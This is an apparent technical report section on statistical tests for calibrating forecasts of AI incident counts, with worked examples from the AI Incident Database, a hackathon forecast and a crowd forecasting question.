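The analyst averages these over all $n$ outcomes to get $\bar G(u)$. In a histogram with $B$ bins, bin $b$ then has height $\bar G(b/B) - \bar G((b-1)/B)$ (*Latent Gaussian Count Time Series*, 2018). If the forecasts are right, the expected histogram is flat.

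In the 100-day example, the first range runs from 0.677 to 0.857. It crosses 0.75, so 41% of that outcome goes in the third quarter of the histogram and 59% in the fourth. Dividing the other four outcomes the same way gives totals of 1.4, 1.3, 1.7 and 0.6 for the four quarters, compared with an expected 1.25 each. Five outcomes are far too few to draw any conclusion from these differences.

Averaging the results over many draws of $v$ gives the non-randomized version. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) proves this and finds that removing this randomness makes tests more powerful. But the contributions are no longer independent uniform numbers, so standard tables of critical values don't apply. The analyst has to simulate counts from the forecast to see how uneven the histogram would be by chance.

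Some researchers use repeated draws as a partial solution. *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* uses 30 draws for each forecast horizon, which gives 840 values for 28 days of demand. The repeated draws are fine for smoothing a histogram, but a test that treated all 840 values as independent would greatly overstate the evidence, because there are only 28 outcomes.

The shape of the histogram suggests what is wrong with a forecast. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) notes that biased forecasts usually give a triangle. If a forecast is too low, outcomes pile up near 1. A forecast that is too narrow gives a histogram with high ends and a low middle. *Bayesian Statistical Inversion for High-Dimensional Computer Model Output and Spatially Distributed Counts* (2025) found this shape when it compared Poisson predictions with particle counts from a NASA satellite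 for 2009–2011, because too many counts fell in the tails.

A negative binomial distribution often suits counts that vary too much for a Poisson forecast. It has a mean $m$ and a size parameter $r$, and its variance is $m + m^2/r$. The variance falls as $r$ increases, and when $r$ is very large the distribution is close to a Poisson distribution. A Poisson count also has a negative binomial distribution when the forecaster's uncertainty about its mean follows a gamma distribution.

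RDocumentation reproduces a simulation from Czado and colleagues with 200 negative binomial counts of mean 5 and size 2. A Poisson forecast with mean 5 has the right average but gives a 4% chance to counts of 0 or 1, which occur 20% of the time. Paul and Meyer wrote the function that draws the histogram, which is in the R package surveillance.

### Dates and ties within a day

When incidents are dated only to the day, a forecast of when the next one will occur becomes a count forecast, because the outcome is a whole number of days. Suppose a forecaster expects an exponentially distributed wait with a mean of 40 days, and the incident is dated to the 30th day. Then u lies between 0.516 and 0.528, a range too narrow to matter. If the mean wait is one day, an incident on the first day gives a much wider range, from 0 to 0.63.

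Forecasts with coarser dates work the same way. A forecaster might give a 30% chance that the first incident of a new kind occurs by June, 25% that it occurs between July and December, and 45% that it comes later or never. An incident in August puts u between 0.30 and 0.55. If December ends without one, u is above 0.55, and waiting longer won't narrow it, because the forecast gives a single probability for "later or never".

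Applying the time-rescaling theorem to whole days can make an exactly correct model look wrong, even for a long series of incidents. Haslinger, Brown and Pipa (2010) showed this in *Discrete Time Rescaling Theorem* using nerve impulses, which neuroscientists usually sort into short time bins. Suppose a forecast gives each day a 20% chance of an incident. Adding up the daily chances between incidents gives intervals of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and so on, but 18% of true exponential intervals would be shorter than 0.2.

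Haslinger and colleagues offer two corrections. One is to simulate many records from the model and compare the observed intervals with the simulated ones instead of with an exponential distribution. The other is exact. If $p_k$ is the forecast chance of at least one incident on the $k$-th day after the last one, and the next incident comes on day $L$, the corrected interval is

$$\tau = -\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \ln(1-p_k) \;-\; \ln(1 - v\,p_L),$$

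where $v$ is again a random number between 0 and 1. With a 20% chance each day, an incident on the third day and $v = 0.5$, this gives 0.45 + 0.11 = 0.55. The corresponding u is 0.42, which is the randomized PIT for a wait of three days, so the exact correction and the randomized PIT are the same calculation. On simulated data and on recordings from a monkey's visual cortex, the two corrections gave nearly identical results and reduced the number of false alarms.

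The exact correction uses only whether a day had any incidents, so it loses information in the AIID, where incidents often share a date. If incidents followed a steady Poisson process at the 2025 rate, about 37% of the intervals between consecutive incidents would be exactly zero, and the uncorrected test would certainly reject even the correct forecast.

*Rescaling, thinning or complementing?* (Gerhard and Gerstner, 2010) handles several events in a bin by giving each event a random time within its bin. This is exact if the forecast rate is constant inside each bin. Suppose the forecast is one incident a day, and one incident occurs on day 3 and three on day 5. Using only the recorded days, the intervals after the first incident are 2, 0 and 0 days. If the random times are 3.30, 5.12, 5.47 and 5.91, the intervals become 1.82, 0.35 and 0.44 days, with u values of 0.84, 0.30 and 0.36.

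Gerhard and Gerstner tested the method on simulated nerve impulses. To keep false rejections at 5%, they had to run the uncorrected test at a nominal level of 1.5% to 1.8%. Their bins were one millisecond long, so nearly all held at most one impulse. Daily counts in the AIID are much higher, so ignoring ties causes a correspondingly larger error.

Random times work less well for a Hawkes forecast because one incident can trigger another on the same day. If the triggering effect fades at a rate of 1 per day, about 37% of directly triggered incidents share a calendar date with the incident that triggered them, rising to 80% at a rate of 5 per day. Uniform random times would erase most of that pattern. Cheysson and Lang (2020), in *Spectral Estimation of Hawkes Processes from Count Data*, note that there is no simple formula for the distribution of event times given the counts, so an analyst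 can't just draw more realistic times from that distribution.

One solution is to ask the forecaster for a rule that updates the rate only at midnight, since someone who sees only dates couldn't follow a faster one. The rate is then constant within each day, so Gerhard and Gerstner's method is exact, although the forecast is no longer quite a Hawkes process. If incidents trigger others within hours, the daily counts will vary more than this forecast allows, and their randomized PIT values can reveal this.

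### A yearly forecast from a hackathon

In November 2025, a team forecast the AIID's yearly totals up to 2030 at the AI Forecasting Hackathon, hosted by Apart Research and BlueDot Impact. The project won first place among more than 35 submissions, according to the team's announcement, *AI Incident Forecasting*. The team used a Poisson regression, which fits a growth curve to past yearly totals and treats each total as a Poisson count with its mean on the curve. They let the growth rate change in 2021, gave recent years more weight, and used a second model to split each total among seven kinds of risk.

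The team checked the method by repeatedly fitting it to earlier years and predicting the next one. The last column below gives the midpoint of the PIT range when each prediction is treated as the mean of a Poisson distribution.

| Year | Predicted | Recorded in the team's file | Poisson PIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | 0.77 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | 0.995 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | 0.78 |

The predictions were fairly good, with an average error of 15.7 incidents compared with 26.4 for a simple baseline that extended recent growth. But they were all too low. A Poisson distribution with mean 120 gives only a 0.6% chance of 149 or more incidents, so the 2023 result is strong evidence against treating the forecast as a Poisson distribution.

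The team's 90% intervals allowed for less predictable totals than this. They came from simulations that added uncertainty about the growth curve and extra variation from a negative binomial distribution. The intervals covered all three test years, but only after the team had tuned their width on those years. Even without the tuning, covering three out of three years would be weak evidence. Intervals that cover 90% of outcomes would cover all three years 73% of the time, and intervals that cover only 70% would still do so 34% of the time.

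For 2025, the forecast's median was 302 incidents, and Stanford HAI reports 362. The team showed the 2025 interval only as a band on a chart, so the PIT value depends on how wide a distribution one assumes around 302. A Poisson distribution is the narrowest reasonable choice. A negative binomial with size 20 has a standard deviation of 70, or 23% of the forecast. The team also gives an average "relative width" of 1.68 for its intervals in the test years. If this width is relative to the prediction, the standard deviation was about half the prediction, which corresponds to a size of about 4.

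| Distribution with mean 302 | PIT if the total is 362 | PIT if the total is 334 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | above 0.999 | 0.97 |
| Negative binomial, size 20 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Negative binomial, size 4 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The last column adjusts for a difference in the data. The team's file had 215 incidents for 2024, whereas Stanford HAI counts 233. The team may have used an earlier copy of the database, or lost some incidents when it matched the file to a separate list of risk categories. Assuming the same share would be missing in 2025, the comparable total is about 334 (362 × 215/233).

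The Poisson forecast clearly fails against one count and is borderline against the other, while both wider forecasts pass against either. The chance of a total of 362 or more is about 0.04% under the Poisson distribution and nearly 20% under the negative binomial with size 20. Comparing growth rates avoids the mismatch between the files and supports a milder criticism. The team predicted growth of 40% from 2024 to 2025, and the AIID's total grew by 55%.

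The team also based its forecast on the incidents already recorded in 2025, scaling them up according to how much of a typical year's total had arrived by the same month. This makes the Poisson calculation too lenient, because only the rest of the year was still uncertain. If, for example, 250 incidents had already been counted and the forecast expected another 52, a final total of 362 would require 112 more, which is over eight standard deviations above the mean for a Poisson count. Incidents from earlier in the year that editors entered late could account for much of such a gap, but a Poisson forecast for the remaining weeks doesn't include them.

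The team's forecast for 2025 is also ambiguous. The results give a median of 302, but elsewhere the team refers to "215 in 2025, after assimilation", meaning after the adjustment for the partial year. Since 215 is also the team's total for 2024, the second figure may be a slip. The choice of figure affects the headline prediction that incidents would increase 6 to 11 times by 2030, which compares the 2030 interval of about 1,250 to 2,500 with 215. Measured from 302, the increase is 4 to 8 times. If we took 215 as the mean of a Poisson forecast for 2025, the actual total would be ten standard deviations above it.

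If the growth curve is too low, most of the forecasts for the seven risk categories will be too low too, so they provide fewer than seven independent tests a year. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* warns that errors may be correlated among forecasts made on the same date, which violates the assumptions of a standard test of uniformity. The yearly totals up to 2030 have the same problem, because their forecast medians all follow a single curve that rises by about 44% a year.

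The team's median forecast for 2026 is 438 incidents, counted by the year in which they occurred. The AIID added 109 incidents from February to April 2026, a pace of about 447 a year, according to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*. Atherton notes that the new records don't all describe events from those three months, so the pace of new entries doesn't show whether the forecast is accurate.

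### A forecast in ranges

A prediction interval is a forecast in ranges. If the team's 90% interval for 2030, 1,250 to 2,500, leaves 5% probability on each side, a total inside it gives a u between 0.05 and 0.95, and a higher total gives a u above 0.95. Forecasting websites use the same format with more ranges. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) asked the site's users how many healthcare cases the OECD's monitor would show for February to May 2026. The table gives the crowd's probabilities on 11 February, the day the question opened, and the range of u that each answer implies.

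| Incidents and hazards | Crowd probability | Range of u |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 75 | 0% | 0 |
| 75 to 104 | 7% | 0–0.07 |
| 105 to 134 | 72.5% | 0.07–0.795 |
| 135 to 164 | 18.5% | 0.795–0.98 |
| 165 or more | 2% | 0.98–1 |

A total between 105 and 134, the range the crowd thought most likely, would test the forecast least, because u could then fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The analyst would need many such questions to learn much from the PIT values. A total of 165 or more would be informative on its own, since the crowd gave it a one-in-fifty chance. A total below 75 would refute the forecast as displayed, which gave it 0%, although that figure may be a small probability rounded down.

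The ranges leave out some detail of the crowd's forecast, but their probabilities still show roughly how spread out it was. A Poisson distribution with mean 125 gives the middle three ranges 3%, 77% and 20%, which is similar to the crowd's forecast. But it gives a count of 165 or more only about 0.04%, roughly a fiftieth of the crowd's 2%. The crowd therefore allowed for much more variation than a Poisson forecast would.

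The crowd may not have allowed for enough growth. The question listed 59 cases for the same four months of 2024 and 103 for 2025, an increase of 75%. Another 75% increase would bring the total to 180, in a range to which the crowd gave a probability of 2%. The range the crowd considered most likely corresponds to growth of 2% to 30%.

The outcome depends on the OECD monitor's monthly chart for healthcare once the May figures are available. The total on the monitor's main page can't settle it because it combines all industries and months. Hazards count as well as incidents. For example, the monitor's healthcare entries include a Bulgarian ombudsman's warning about a proposed system for reviewing medical disability decisions, even though the system had not yet harmed anyone.

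Scoring the crowd also requires choosing which day's forecast to use. On the opening day, the site compared each probability with an equal split of 20% per range, so the crowd's forecast was only hours old and may have come from a few people. By the time the question closed at the end of May, users could look up the monitor's figures for February, March and April, so they had little more than one month's count left to predict.

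## Choosing tests and knowing how many incidents they need

Residuals can reveal several faults in a forecast, such as the wrong number of incidents or the right number with the wrong spacing, and a test that detects one fault well may be useless for another. It therefore makes sense to run a short series of tests, starting with the simplest. The tutorial *Hawkes Processes* (2015) checks the number of incidents first, then the distribution of the rescaled intervals, and then whether the intervals are independent.

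The thresholds below assume that the test data were not used to fit the forecast and that the analyst decided in advance when the record would end. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) emphasises that all classical tests require the second condition.

### The total count

For a Poisson forecast, the first test compares the number of incidents with the final value of the compensator. In the 100-day example, that value was 14 expected incidents, and the database recorded 12. A Poisson count with mean 14 is 12 or lower about 36% of the time. The forecast passes because doubling that gives a two-sided p-value of 0.72, roughly the chance of a result at least this surprising in either direction.

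Suppose the forecaster had predicted twice the rate throughout, for a total of 28. The chance of 12 or fewer incidents would be 0.06% and the p-value would be 0.001, so the forecast would clearly fail.

The count test ignores when the incidents happened. If all twelve had occurred in the first week, the p-value for the original forecast would still be 0.72. An overestimate in spring can also cancel an underestimate in autumn.

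For a Hawkes forecast, or a forecaster who learns the rate along the way, the count doesn't have a Poisson distribution with the compensator's final value as its mean. The analyst can instead simulate many records from the forecast and see where the actual total falls among the simulated totals. Another option, based on Vovk's result, is to choose a compensator value in advance, such as 50, and compare the number of incidents that occur by the time the compensator reaches 50 with a Poisson distribution with mean 50.

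### Histograms and quantile plots

A p-value doesn't show how a forecast is miscalibrated, so Arnold and colleagues recommend also looking at a PIT histogram. Besides the triangles and U shapes described earlier, a histogram can have a hump in the middle, which suggests that the forecast distributions are too wide.

A histogram with too many values near 1 suggests that the forecast rate is too high if the values come from waits, but too low if they come from counts.

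| Shape of histogram | PIT values of waits | PIT values of counts |
|---|---|---|
| Too many values near 0 | Forecast rate too low | Forecast counts too high |
| Too many values near 1 | Forecast rate too high | Forecast counts too low |
| U shape | Incidents come in bursts separated by lulls | Counts vary more than forecast |
| Hump in the middle | Incidents are too evenly spaced | Counts vary less than forecast |

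The exact shape is easy to work out for waits when the forecast is wrong by a constant factor. If the true rate is $r$ times the forecast, a rescaled interval exceeds $c$ with probability $e^{-rc}$, so the PIT value exceeds $x$ with probability $(1-x)^r$. The histogram then follows the density

$$r(1-x)^{r-1}.$$

When the true rate is double the forecast, the curve is a straight line falling from 2 to 0. When the true rate is half the forecast, the curve starts at 0.5 and rises steeply near 1.

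With few incidents, the histogram's shape depends heavily on where you draw the bin edges. Dividing the twelve PIT values from the example into quarters gives counts of 1, 3, 3 and 5, which seem to lean toward high values. But two of the values in the last quarter are 0.753, just over the 0.75 boundary. Dividing the same values into thirds gives 3, 4 and 5, which is close to flat.

A quantile plot avoids bins. The analyst sorts the rescaled intervals and plots each one against the value expected at its rank in a sample of the same size from an exponential distribution with mean 1. If the forecast is correct, the points scatter around the diagonal. If the forecast rate is too high by a constant factor, the line is steeper. Unexpectedly long lulls bend the top of the plot upwards. In a sample of twelve, the expected values are 3.1 for the longest interval and 2.1 for the second longest. In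 the example, both are 2.6. Under the doubled forecast, both would be 5.2 and the whole plot would be twice as steep.

### Measuring the distance from uniform

Three standard tests turn the visual comparison into a number. Let $F_n(x)$ be the share of the $n$ PIT values at or below $x$, which should be close to $x$ itself. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \max_x |F_n(x) - x|.$$

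The Cramér-von Mises statistic adds up the squared gaps over the whole range, and the Anderson-Darling statistic gives more weight to gaps near 0 and 1:

$$W^2 = n\int_0^1 (F_n(x)-x)^2\,dx, \qquad A^2 = n\int_0^1 \frac{(F_n(x)-x)^2}{x(1-x)}\,dx.$$

In the example, the largest gap occurs at a PIT value just below 0.45. Three of the twelve PIT values (25%) are lower than that, but the forecast implies that 45% should be, so $D$ is 0.20. *Kolmogorov–Smirnov Tables* (O'Connor, 2011) gives a 5% critical value of 0.375 for twelve observations. The forecast passes because $D$ is below this value.

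The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also rejects the doubled forecast. $D$ is 0.45, almost exactly the 1% critical value, so the p-value is about 0.01, ten times that of the count test. The Anderson-Darling test rejects the forecast more strongly, with a p-value of about 0.001, because it is especially sensitive to PIT values near 1. Doubling the rate raises the two highest PIT values from 0.93 to 0.994.

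The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a weak way to detect a wrong rate, even with more data. If the true rate is 1.5 times the forecast, the largest gap between the true distribution of PIT values and the uniform distribution is 0.148. With $n$ incidents, the 5% critical value is about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$, which falls to 0.148 only when $n$ reaches about 84. The count test has an 80% chance of detecting the same error with about 59 recorded incidents.

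All three tests can detect a model of the wrong form. *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes in Large Populations* (2026) applied point-process versions of them to 1,000 simulated records of deaths. The lifetimes followed a Weibull distribution, but the model being tested was a Gompertz distribution, in which the risk of death rises exponentially with age. Each test rejected the Gompertz model much more often than its significance level.

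### Where Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests are blind

An analyst can apply the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the intervals between incidents, as above, or to the times of the incidents. The second version divides the compensator's value at each incident by its final value. If a Poisson forecast is right, these fractions should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

Shchur, Türkmen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes* that each version misses a serious kind of error. The test on event times checks only how the incidents are spread over the record, not how many there are. In the example, the largest gap is 0.25 for both the original forecast and the doubled one, because doubling the compensator leaves every fraction unchanged. A forecast scaled up to 1,400 incidents would also pass, with the same gap.

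The test on intervals can miss the opposite failure, in which the incidents stop. Suppose a forecaster expects 362 incidents spread evenly over a year, but the database stops adding entries halfway through, with 181 recorded. The intervals up to that point look normal. The long gap that follows adds only one unusual interval, which can change the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance by at most 1/182. If the analyst uses only completed intervals, the gap has no effect. The test on event times and the count test would both catch this failure easily.

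Shchur and colleagues propose a statistic that responds to both the number of incidents and their spacing. They square the rescaled intervals, add them up, and divide by the compensator's final value $V$:

$$\psi = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{N+1} \tau_i^2.$$

The sum has $N+1$ terms because it includes the unfinished interval at the end. If a Poisson forecast is right, $\psi$ has mean $2(V + e^{-V} - 1)/V$, which is close to 2 for a long record. Long gaps raise $\psi$ sharply. In the example of the database that stops halfway through the year, the unfinished interval alone adds $181^2/362$, or about 90.

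For the twelve incidents, $\psi$ is 1.64, and its expected value under the forecast is 1.86 with a standard deviation of 0.65. Under the doubled forecast, $\psi$ is 3.28, which is 2.7 standard deviations above that forecast's expected value. The distribution of $\psi$ has no simple formula, so Shchur and colleagues obtain p-values by simulating records from the forecast.

One simulation study compared four statistics on records with an expected length of 100 events. The records departed from a Poisson process in six ways, including a lower rate, an early stop, and Hawkes clustering. The new statistic was best or nearly best in five of the six cases. It was weaker when events were too evenly spaced.

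The squared-spacing statistic also did well on real data, but less consistently. The researchers trained a neural network on normal server logs and tried to distinguish them from logs in which 1% of network packets had been corrupted. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the squared-spacing statistic scored 95.5, compared with 62.1 for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on intervals and 57.4 for the one on event times. But in distinguishing earthquakes around Hemet, California, from those around San Mateo, the test on intervals scored higher, 98.7 to 92.6.

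The squared-spacing statistic can also miss faults, because two of them can cancel. $\psi$ falls when incidents are more frequent than forecast, since the intervals shrink, and rises when they are more clustered than forecast. A forecast with both faults can have an average $\psi$ of about 2, so this statistic is a useful addition to the count test but can't replace it.

### Variance and correlation

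The variance of the rescaled intervals gives a more direct check on spacing. An exponential distribution with mean 1 also has variance 1. Dividing the sample variance by the square of the sample mean works best, because the ratio doesn't change if the forecast rate is wrong by a constant factor. A ratio well above 1 suggests bursts and lulls, and one well below 1 suggests overly regular spacing.

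Suppose a forecaster predicts a constant rate, but the true rate alternates between half and one and a half times that level, in long stretches of equal length. The forecast total is right on average, but a quarter of the rescaled intervals have a mean of 2 and the rest have a mean of 2/3, so the variance ratio is 1.67. For a correct forecast, the ratio has a standard deviation of about $2/\sqrt{n}$, so with 362 intervals it should be within about 0.2 of 1. A ratio near 1.67 would be overwhelming evidence against the forecast. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test might well miss the problem, because the largest gap between the distribution of these intervals and the exponential distribution expected under a correct forecast is 0.06, below the critical value of 0.07.

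The variance ratio doesn't depend on the order of the intervals, so shuffling them would remove the long stretches of high and low rates without changing the ratio. The last test therefore measures the correlation between each residual and the next. In the alternating example, the correlation between successive rescaled intervals is about 0.2, because a long interval usually belongs to a slow stretch, so the next one is probably long too.

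If the residuals are independent, the correlation between successive residuals has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Detecting a true correlation of 0.2 with 80% power takes about 200 intervals, and detecting one of 0.1 takes about 800. Even a correlation of zero doesn't prove independence, as *Hawkes Processes* notes. Plotting each PIT value against the next can reveal other patterns, such as extreme values, high or low, that follow one another.

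Twelve incidents are too few for either test. In the example, the variance ratio is 0.56, which is less than one standard deviation (0.46) below its expected value of 0.92 for twelve intervals. The correlation is 0.13 for the rescaled intervals but −0.08 for the PIT values, so even its sign is unclear.

The table gives the results for the original forecast and the doubled one.

| Statistic | Forecast of 14 | Forecast of 28 | For comparison |
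|---|---|---|---|
| p-value of the count, 12 | 0.72 | 0.001 | Reject below 0.05 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, intervals | 0.20 | 0.45 | Reject above 0.375 |
| Cramér-von Mises, intervals | 0.13 | 0.97 | Reject above about 0.46 |
| Anderson-Darling, intervals | 0.75 | 6.1 | Reject above about 2.5 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, event times | 0.25 | 0.25 | Reject above 0.375 |
| Squared spacings | 1.64 | 3.28 | Expected value about 1.9 |
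| Variance ratio | 0.56 | 0.56 | Expected value about 0.9 |
| Correlation of successive intervals | 0.13 | 0.13 | Reject beyond about ±0.57 |

Three of the statistics are the same in both columns. They can't detect a rate that is wrong by a constant factor, however large the factor or the sample.

A simple way to use several tests is to name one as the main test before seeing the data and use the others to diagnose faults. The count test is a sensible main test if the main concern is the number of incidents. Combining the p-values into one overall verdict is more complicated, and when Shchur and colleagues did this for separate tests of the count and the event times, using Fisher's standard method, it consistently reduced accuracy.

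Other kinds of residual may work better than rescaling if the main concern is when the rate changes. Thinning randomly deletes incidents, deleting more where the forecast rate is high. Complementing adds simulated incidents where the forecast rate is low. With either method, a correct forecast leaves a Poisson process with a constant rate. Gerhard and Gerstner compared these methods with rescaling on simulated nerve impulses. Thinning and complementing were better at detecting errors in how the rate varied over time, while rescaling was slightly better when the model had the wrong distribution of intervals between impulses.

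### How many incidents a count test needs

A test's power is its chance of rejecting a forecast that is wrong by a stated amount. For the count test, power is easy to calculate using the square root of the count. The standard deviation of a Poisson count grows with its mean, but the standard deviation of its square root is about 1/2 unless the mean is very small.

Let $L$ be the number of incidents the forecast expected, and suppose the true rate is $r$ times the forecast. The square root of the count is then centred near $\sqrt{rL}$ instead of $\sqrt{L}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the square root is more than 1.96 standard deviations from $\sqrt{L}$. To reject 80% of the time, the true centre has to be another 0.84 standard deviations beyond that threshold. The distance between the two centres must therefore be

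$$\sqrt{L}\,|\sqrt{r}-1| = \frac{1.96+0.84}{2} = 1.4, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L = \frac{1.96}{(\sqrt{r}-1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 in the last formula is $1.4^2$ and matches the critical value only by coincidence. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives a similar formula for comparing two groups, with 4 in the numerator. Each group needs about twice as many events as a forecast test does, because both groups' counts are uncertain, whereas a forecast's expected total is fixed.

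The table shows how many expected incidents the test needs and how long they would take to accumulate if the forecast were 362 a year (the AIID's total for 2025) or 52 a year (one seventh of that).

| True rate divided by forecast | Expected incidents needed | Time at 362 a year | Time at 52 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 12 days | 11 weeks |
| 1.5 | 39 | 6 weeks | 9 months |
| 1.2 | 215 | 7 months | 4 years |
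| 1.1 | 823 | 2.3 years | 16 years |
| 0.8 | 176 | 6 months | 3.4 years |
| 0.5 | 23 | 3 weeks | 5 months |

The approximation is good enough for planning. With 39 expected incidents and a true rate 1.5 times the forecast, the exact Poisson calculation gives a power of about 78%. Assuming Poisson variation is a larger problem, because clustering would increase all the required incident counts.

A year of AIID data is now enough to test a forecast of the total fairly well. With 362 expected incidents, the count test has 80% power if the true rate is about 15% above the forecast or 14% below it. Stanford HAI reports that the annual number stayed below 100 until 2022. With 100 expected incidents, the true rate would have to be 30% above the forecast for the test to have the same power.

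The OECD's monitor has many more entries than the AIID, but it can list one event several times, and duplicates don't provide independent evidence. Stanford HAI puts the monitor's six-month average at 326 incidents a month. If those were all separate events with Poisson variation, one month would provide nearly as much power as a year of the AIID.

Forecasts for single risk categories are much harder to test. If the 362 incidents of 2025 were split equally among the hackathon team's seven kinds of risk, each category would have about 52, and a yearly count test would have 80% power only if the true rate were at least 43% above the forecast. The real split is likely to be uneven, and in a category with ten expected incidents a year, the true rate would have to be about double the forecast for the same power. A forecaster could therefore be wrong by a third in most categories and still pass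 most of the tests.

### When no incident occurs

The square-root approximation breaks down for rare severe incidents, but the exact calculation is simple. Under a Poisson forecast with an expected count of $L$, the probability of no incidents is $e^{-L}$, which is 5% when $L = -\ln 0.05$, or 3.0. After an incident-free period, we can therefore reject a forecast at the 5% level only if its expected count was about three or more. Columbia University uses the same calculation to derive the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on a rate at $3/n$ after $n$ trials without an event. These tests are one-sided and can detect only forecasts that are too high. A two-sided test needs an expected count of 3.7.

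Such forecasts can take decades to reject. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a severe incident each year, independently of other years, the probability of seeing none doesn't fall below 5% until the 29th year.

Even when the forecast is three incidents, the test detects only large errors. If the true expected number is 1.5, half the forecast, the chance of no incidents is only 22%. That chance reaches 80% only when the true expected number falls to about 0.22, making the forecast more than 13 times too high.

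A forecast is even harder to refute when the forecaster is uncertain about the rate. Suppose the forecaster's beliefs about the rate follow the gamma distribution used earlier, with $a = 4$, so that the standard deviation is half the mean. The probability of no incidents then falls to 5% only when the expected number of incidents reaches 4.5. With $a = 1$, where the standard deviation equals the mean, the expected number would have to reach 19.

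A single incident can refute a forecast that the risk was very low. If the forecast expected fewer than 0.051 incidents, or about one every 20 years for a one-year forecast, the chance of at least one is below 5%. The chance of no incidents is below 5% only if the forecast expected more than about 3. Between these limits, one period is usually too short to test a forecast well. For example, a forecaster who expects one severe incident every five years fails a one-year test only if there are two or more.

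Combining forecasts is one way to get more evidence. If a forecaster expects 0.3 incidents in each of ten categories, the total is 3, and a period with no incidents in any category is enough to reject the forecasts as a set. This works only if the forecasts treat the categories as independent, and it doesn't show which of the ten forecasts was wrong.

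## Forecasts fitted, tuned or checked repeatedly on the same data

The tests so far assume that nobody used the test data to build the forecast and that the analyst chose in advance when the record would end. Real projects often break both assumptions. Analysts fit a model to the recorded incidents and test it on the same incidents, which makes the forecast look better than it is. They also check a live forecast every month and stop once it looks bad, which makes it look worse than it is.

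### Why fitted residuals look too good

If an analyst fits a constant rate to the record of twelve incidents in 100 days, the best-fitting rate is 0.12 a day. As with the fitted yearly rate earlier, the expected total equals the observed total by construction, so the forecast can't fail the count test.

A model with a fitted rate can still fail the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the rescaled intervals, but it fails too rarely. Fitting the rate pulls the average rescaled interval towards 1, which usually shrinks the gap between the observed distribution and the exponential one. With twelve intervals, the usual 5% critical value is 0.375, but the correct value for a fitted rate is about 0.30. In large samples the correct value is about $1.09/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1.36/\sqrt{n}$. An analyst who uses the usual critical value will reject a true constant-rate model less than 1% of the time instead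 of 5%. In this example the largest gap is 0.22, so the fitted model passes with either value.

A test that rejects true models too rarely also lets more wrong models through. Collecting more data doesn't fix this. Baars, Can and Laeven (2026), in *Asymptotically Distribution-Free Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes*, point out that the error in the fitted parameters shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the record's length. The smallest discrepancy that a test can detect shrinks at the same rate, so the fitting error never becomes negligible by comparison.

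The problem is severe for a Hawkes model, which has three parameters to adjust. Baars and colleagues simulated 500 records from a Hawkes process, each with about 5,000 events, then fitted a Hawkes model to each record and tested it at the 5% level. A sound test would have rejected about 25 of the 500. The usual test on rescaled intervals rejected none with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér-von Mises or Anderson-Darling statistic. Another uncorrected test, based on how the count minus the compensator fluctuated over the record, rejected none or one. Even at the 20% level, where about 100 rejections would be expected, the interval test rejected at most three.

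### Removing the effect of the fitted parameters

To correct for the effect of fitting, Baars and colleagues use a method that the statistician Estate Khmaladze introduced in 1981. Let $X(t)$ be the number of events up to time $t$ minus the fitted compensator, and let $T$ be the length of the record. If the model family is right, $X$ fluctuates randomly around zero, but the small error in the fitted parameters adds a nearly linear trend. The correction removes any linear trend in four steps.

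1. Fit the model and calculate $X(t)$ over the whole record.
2. At each moment $s$, find the average slope of $X$ over the rest of the record, and subtract the accumulated slopes:

$$M(t) = X(t) - \int_0^t \frac{X(T)-X(s)}{T-s}\,ds.$$

3. Cut the first 90% of the record into equal pieces. For each piece, take the change in $M$ and divide it by the square root of the number of events expected in the piece.
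4. Test whether the resulting numbers look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

A straight line has the same slope over any remaining stretch, so step 2 cancels it exactly. The method leaves out the last 10% because an average slope over a very short stretch is unstable.

For a constant-rate model, $M$ compares the incidents on each day with the average rate over the rest of the record, and the fitted rate drops out of the calculation. In the 100-day example, nine incidents remain in the 86 days after the incident on day 14, so the comparison rate is 0.105 a day instead of the fitted 0.12.

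In the simulations with about 5,000 events, the corrected tests rejected the true Hawkes model 32 to 39 times out of 500, somewhat more often than the target of 25. With records ten times as long, they rejected it 20 to 25 times.

The correction also made some wrong models easier to detect. When the events came from a Poisson process whose rate rose and fell in a regular cycle, the corrected tests rejected the fitted Hawkes model in 242 to 341 of the 500 records, compared with 163 to 193 for the test on rescaled intervals.

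Baars and colleagues conclude that the interval test has less power against any alternative, but their results include exceptions. In one experiment, they fitted the cyclical data with a Hawkes model in which the effect of an event fades according to a power law instead of exponentially. The interval test rejected this model in all 500 records, while the corrected tests rejected it in only 131 to 173. A likely reason is that the corrected test reduces each of the shorter records to 18 numbers, each covering a piece with hundreds of events, so it can't detect unusual spacing within a piece.

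The same coarseness makes the results on real data less decisive. For Ogata's 483 Japanese earthquakes, the interval test gave the fitted model a p-value of 0.64. The corrected test, based on only six numbers, gave 0.11 with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and 0.057 with Anderson-Darling. For 191 cases of Rocky Mountain spotted fever in Florida, all three corrected tests rejected an epidemic model at the 5% level, but none of the interval tests did.

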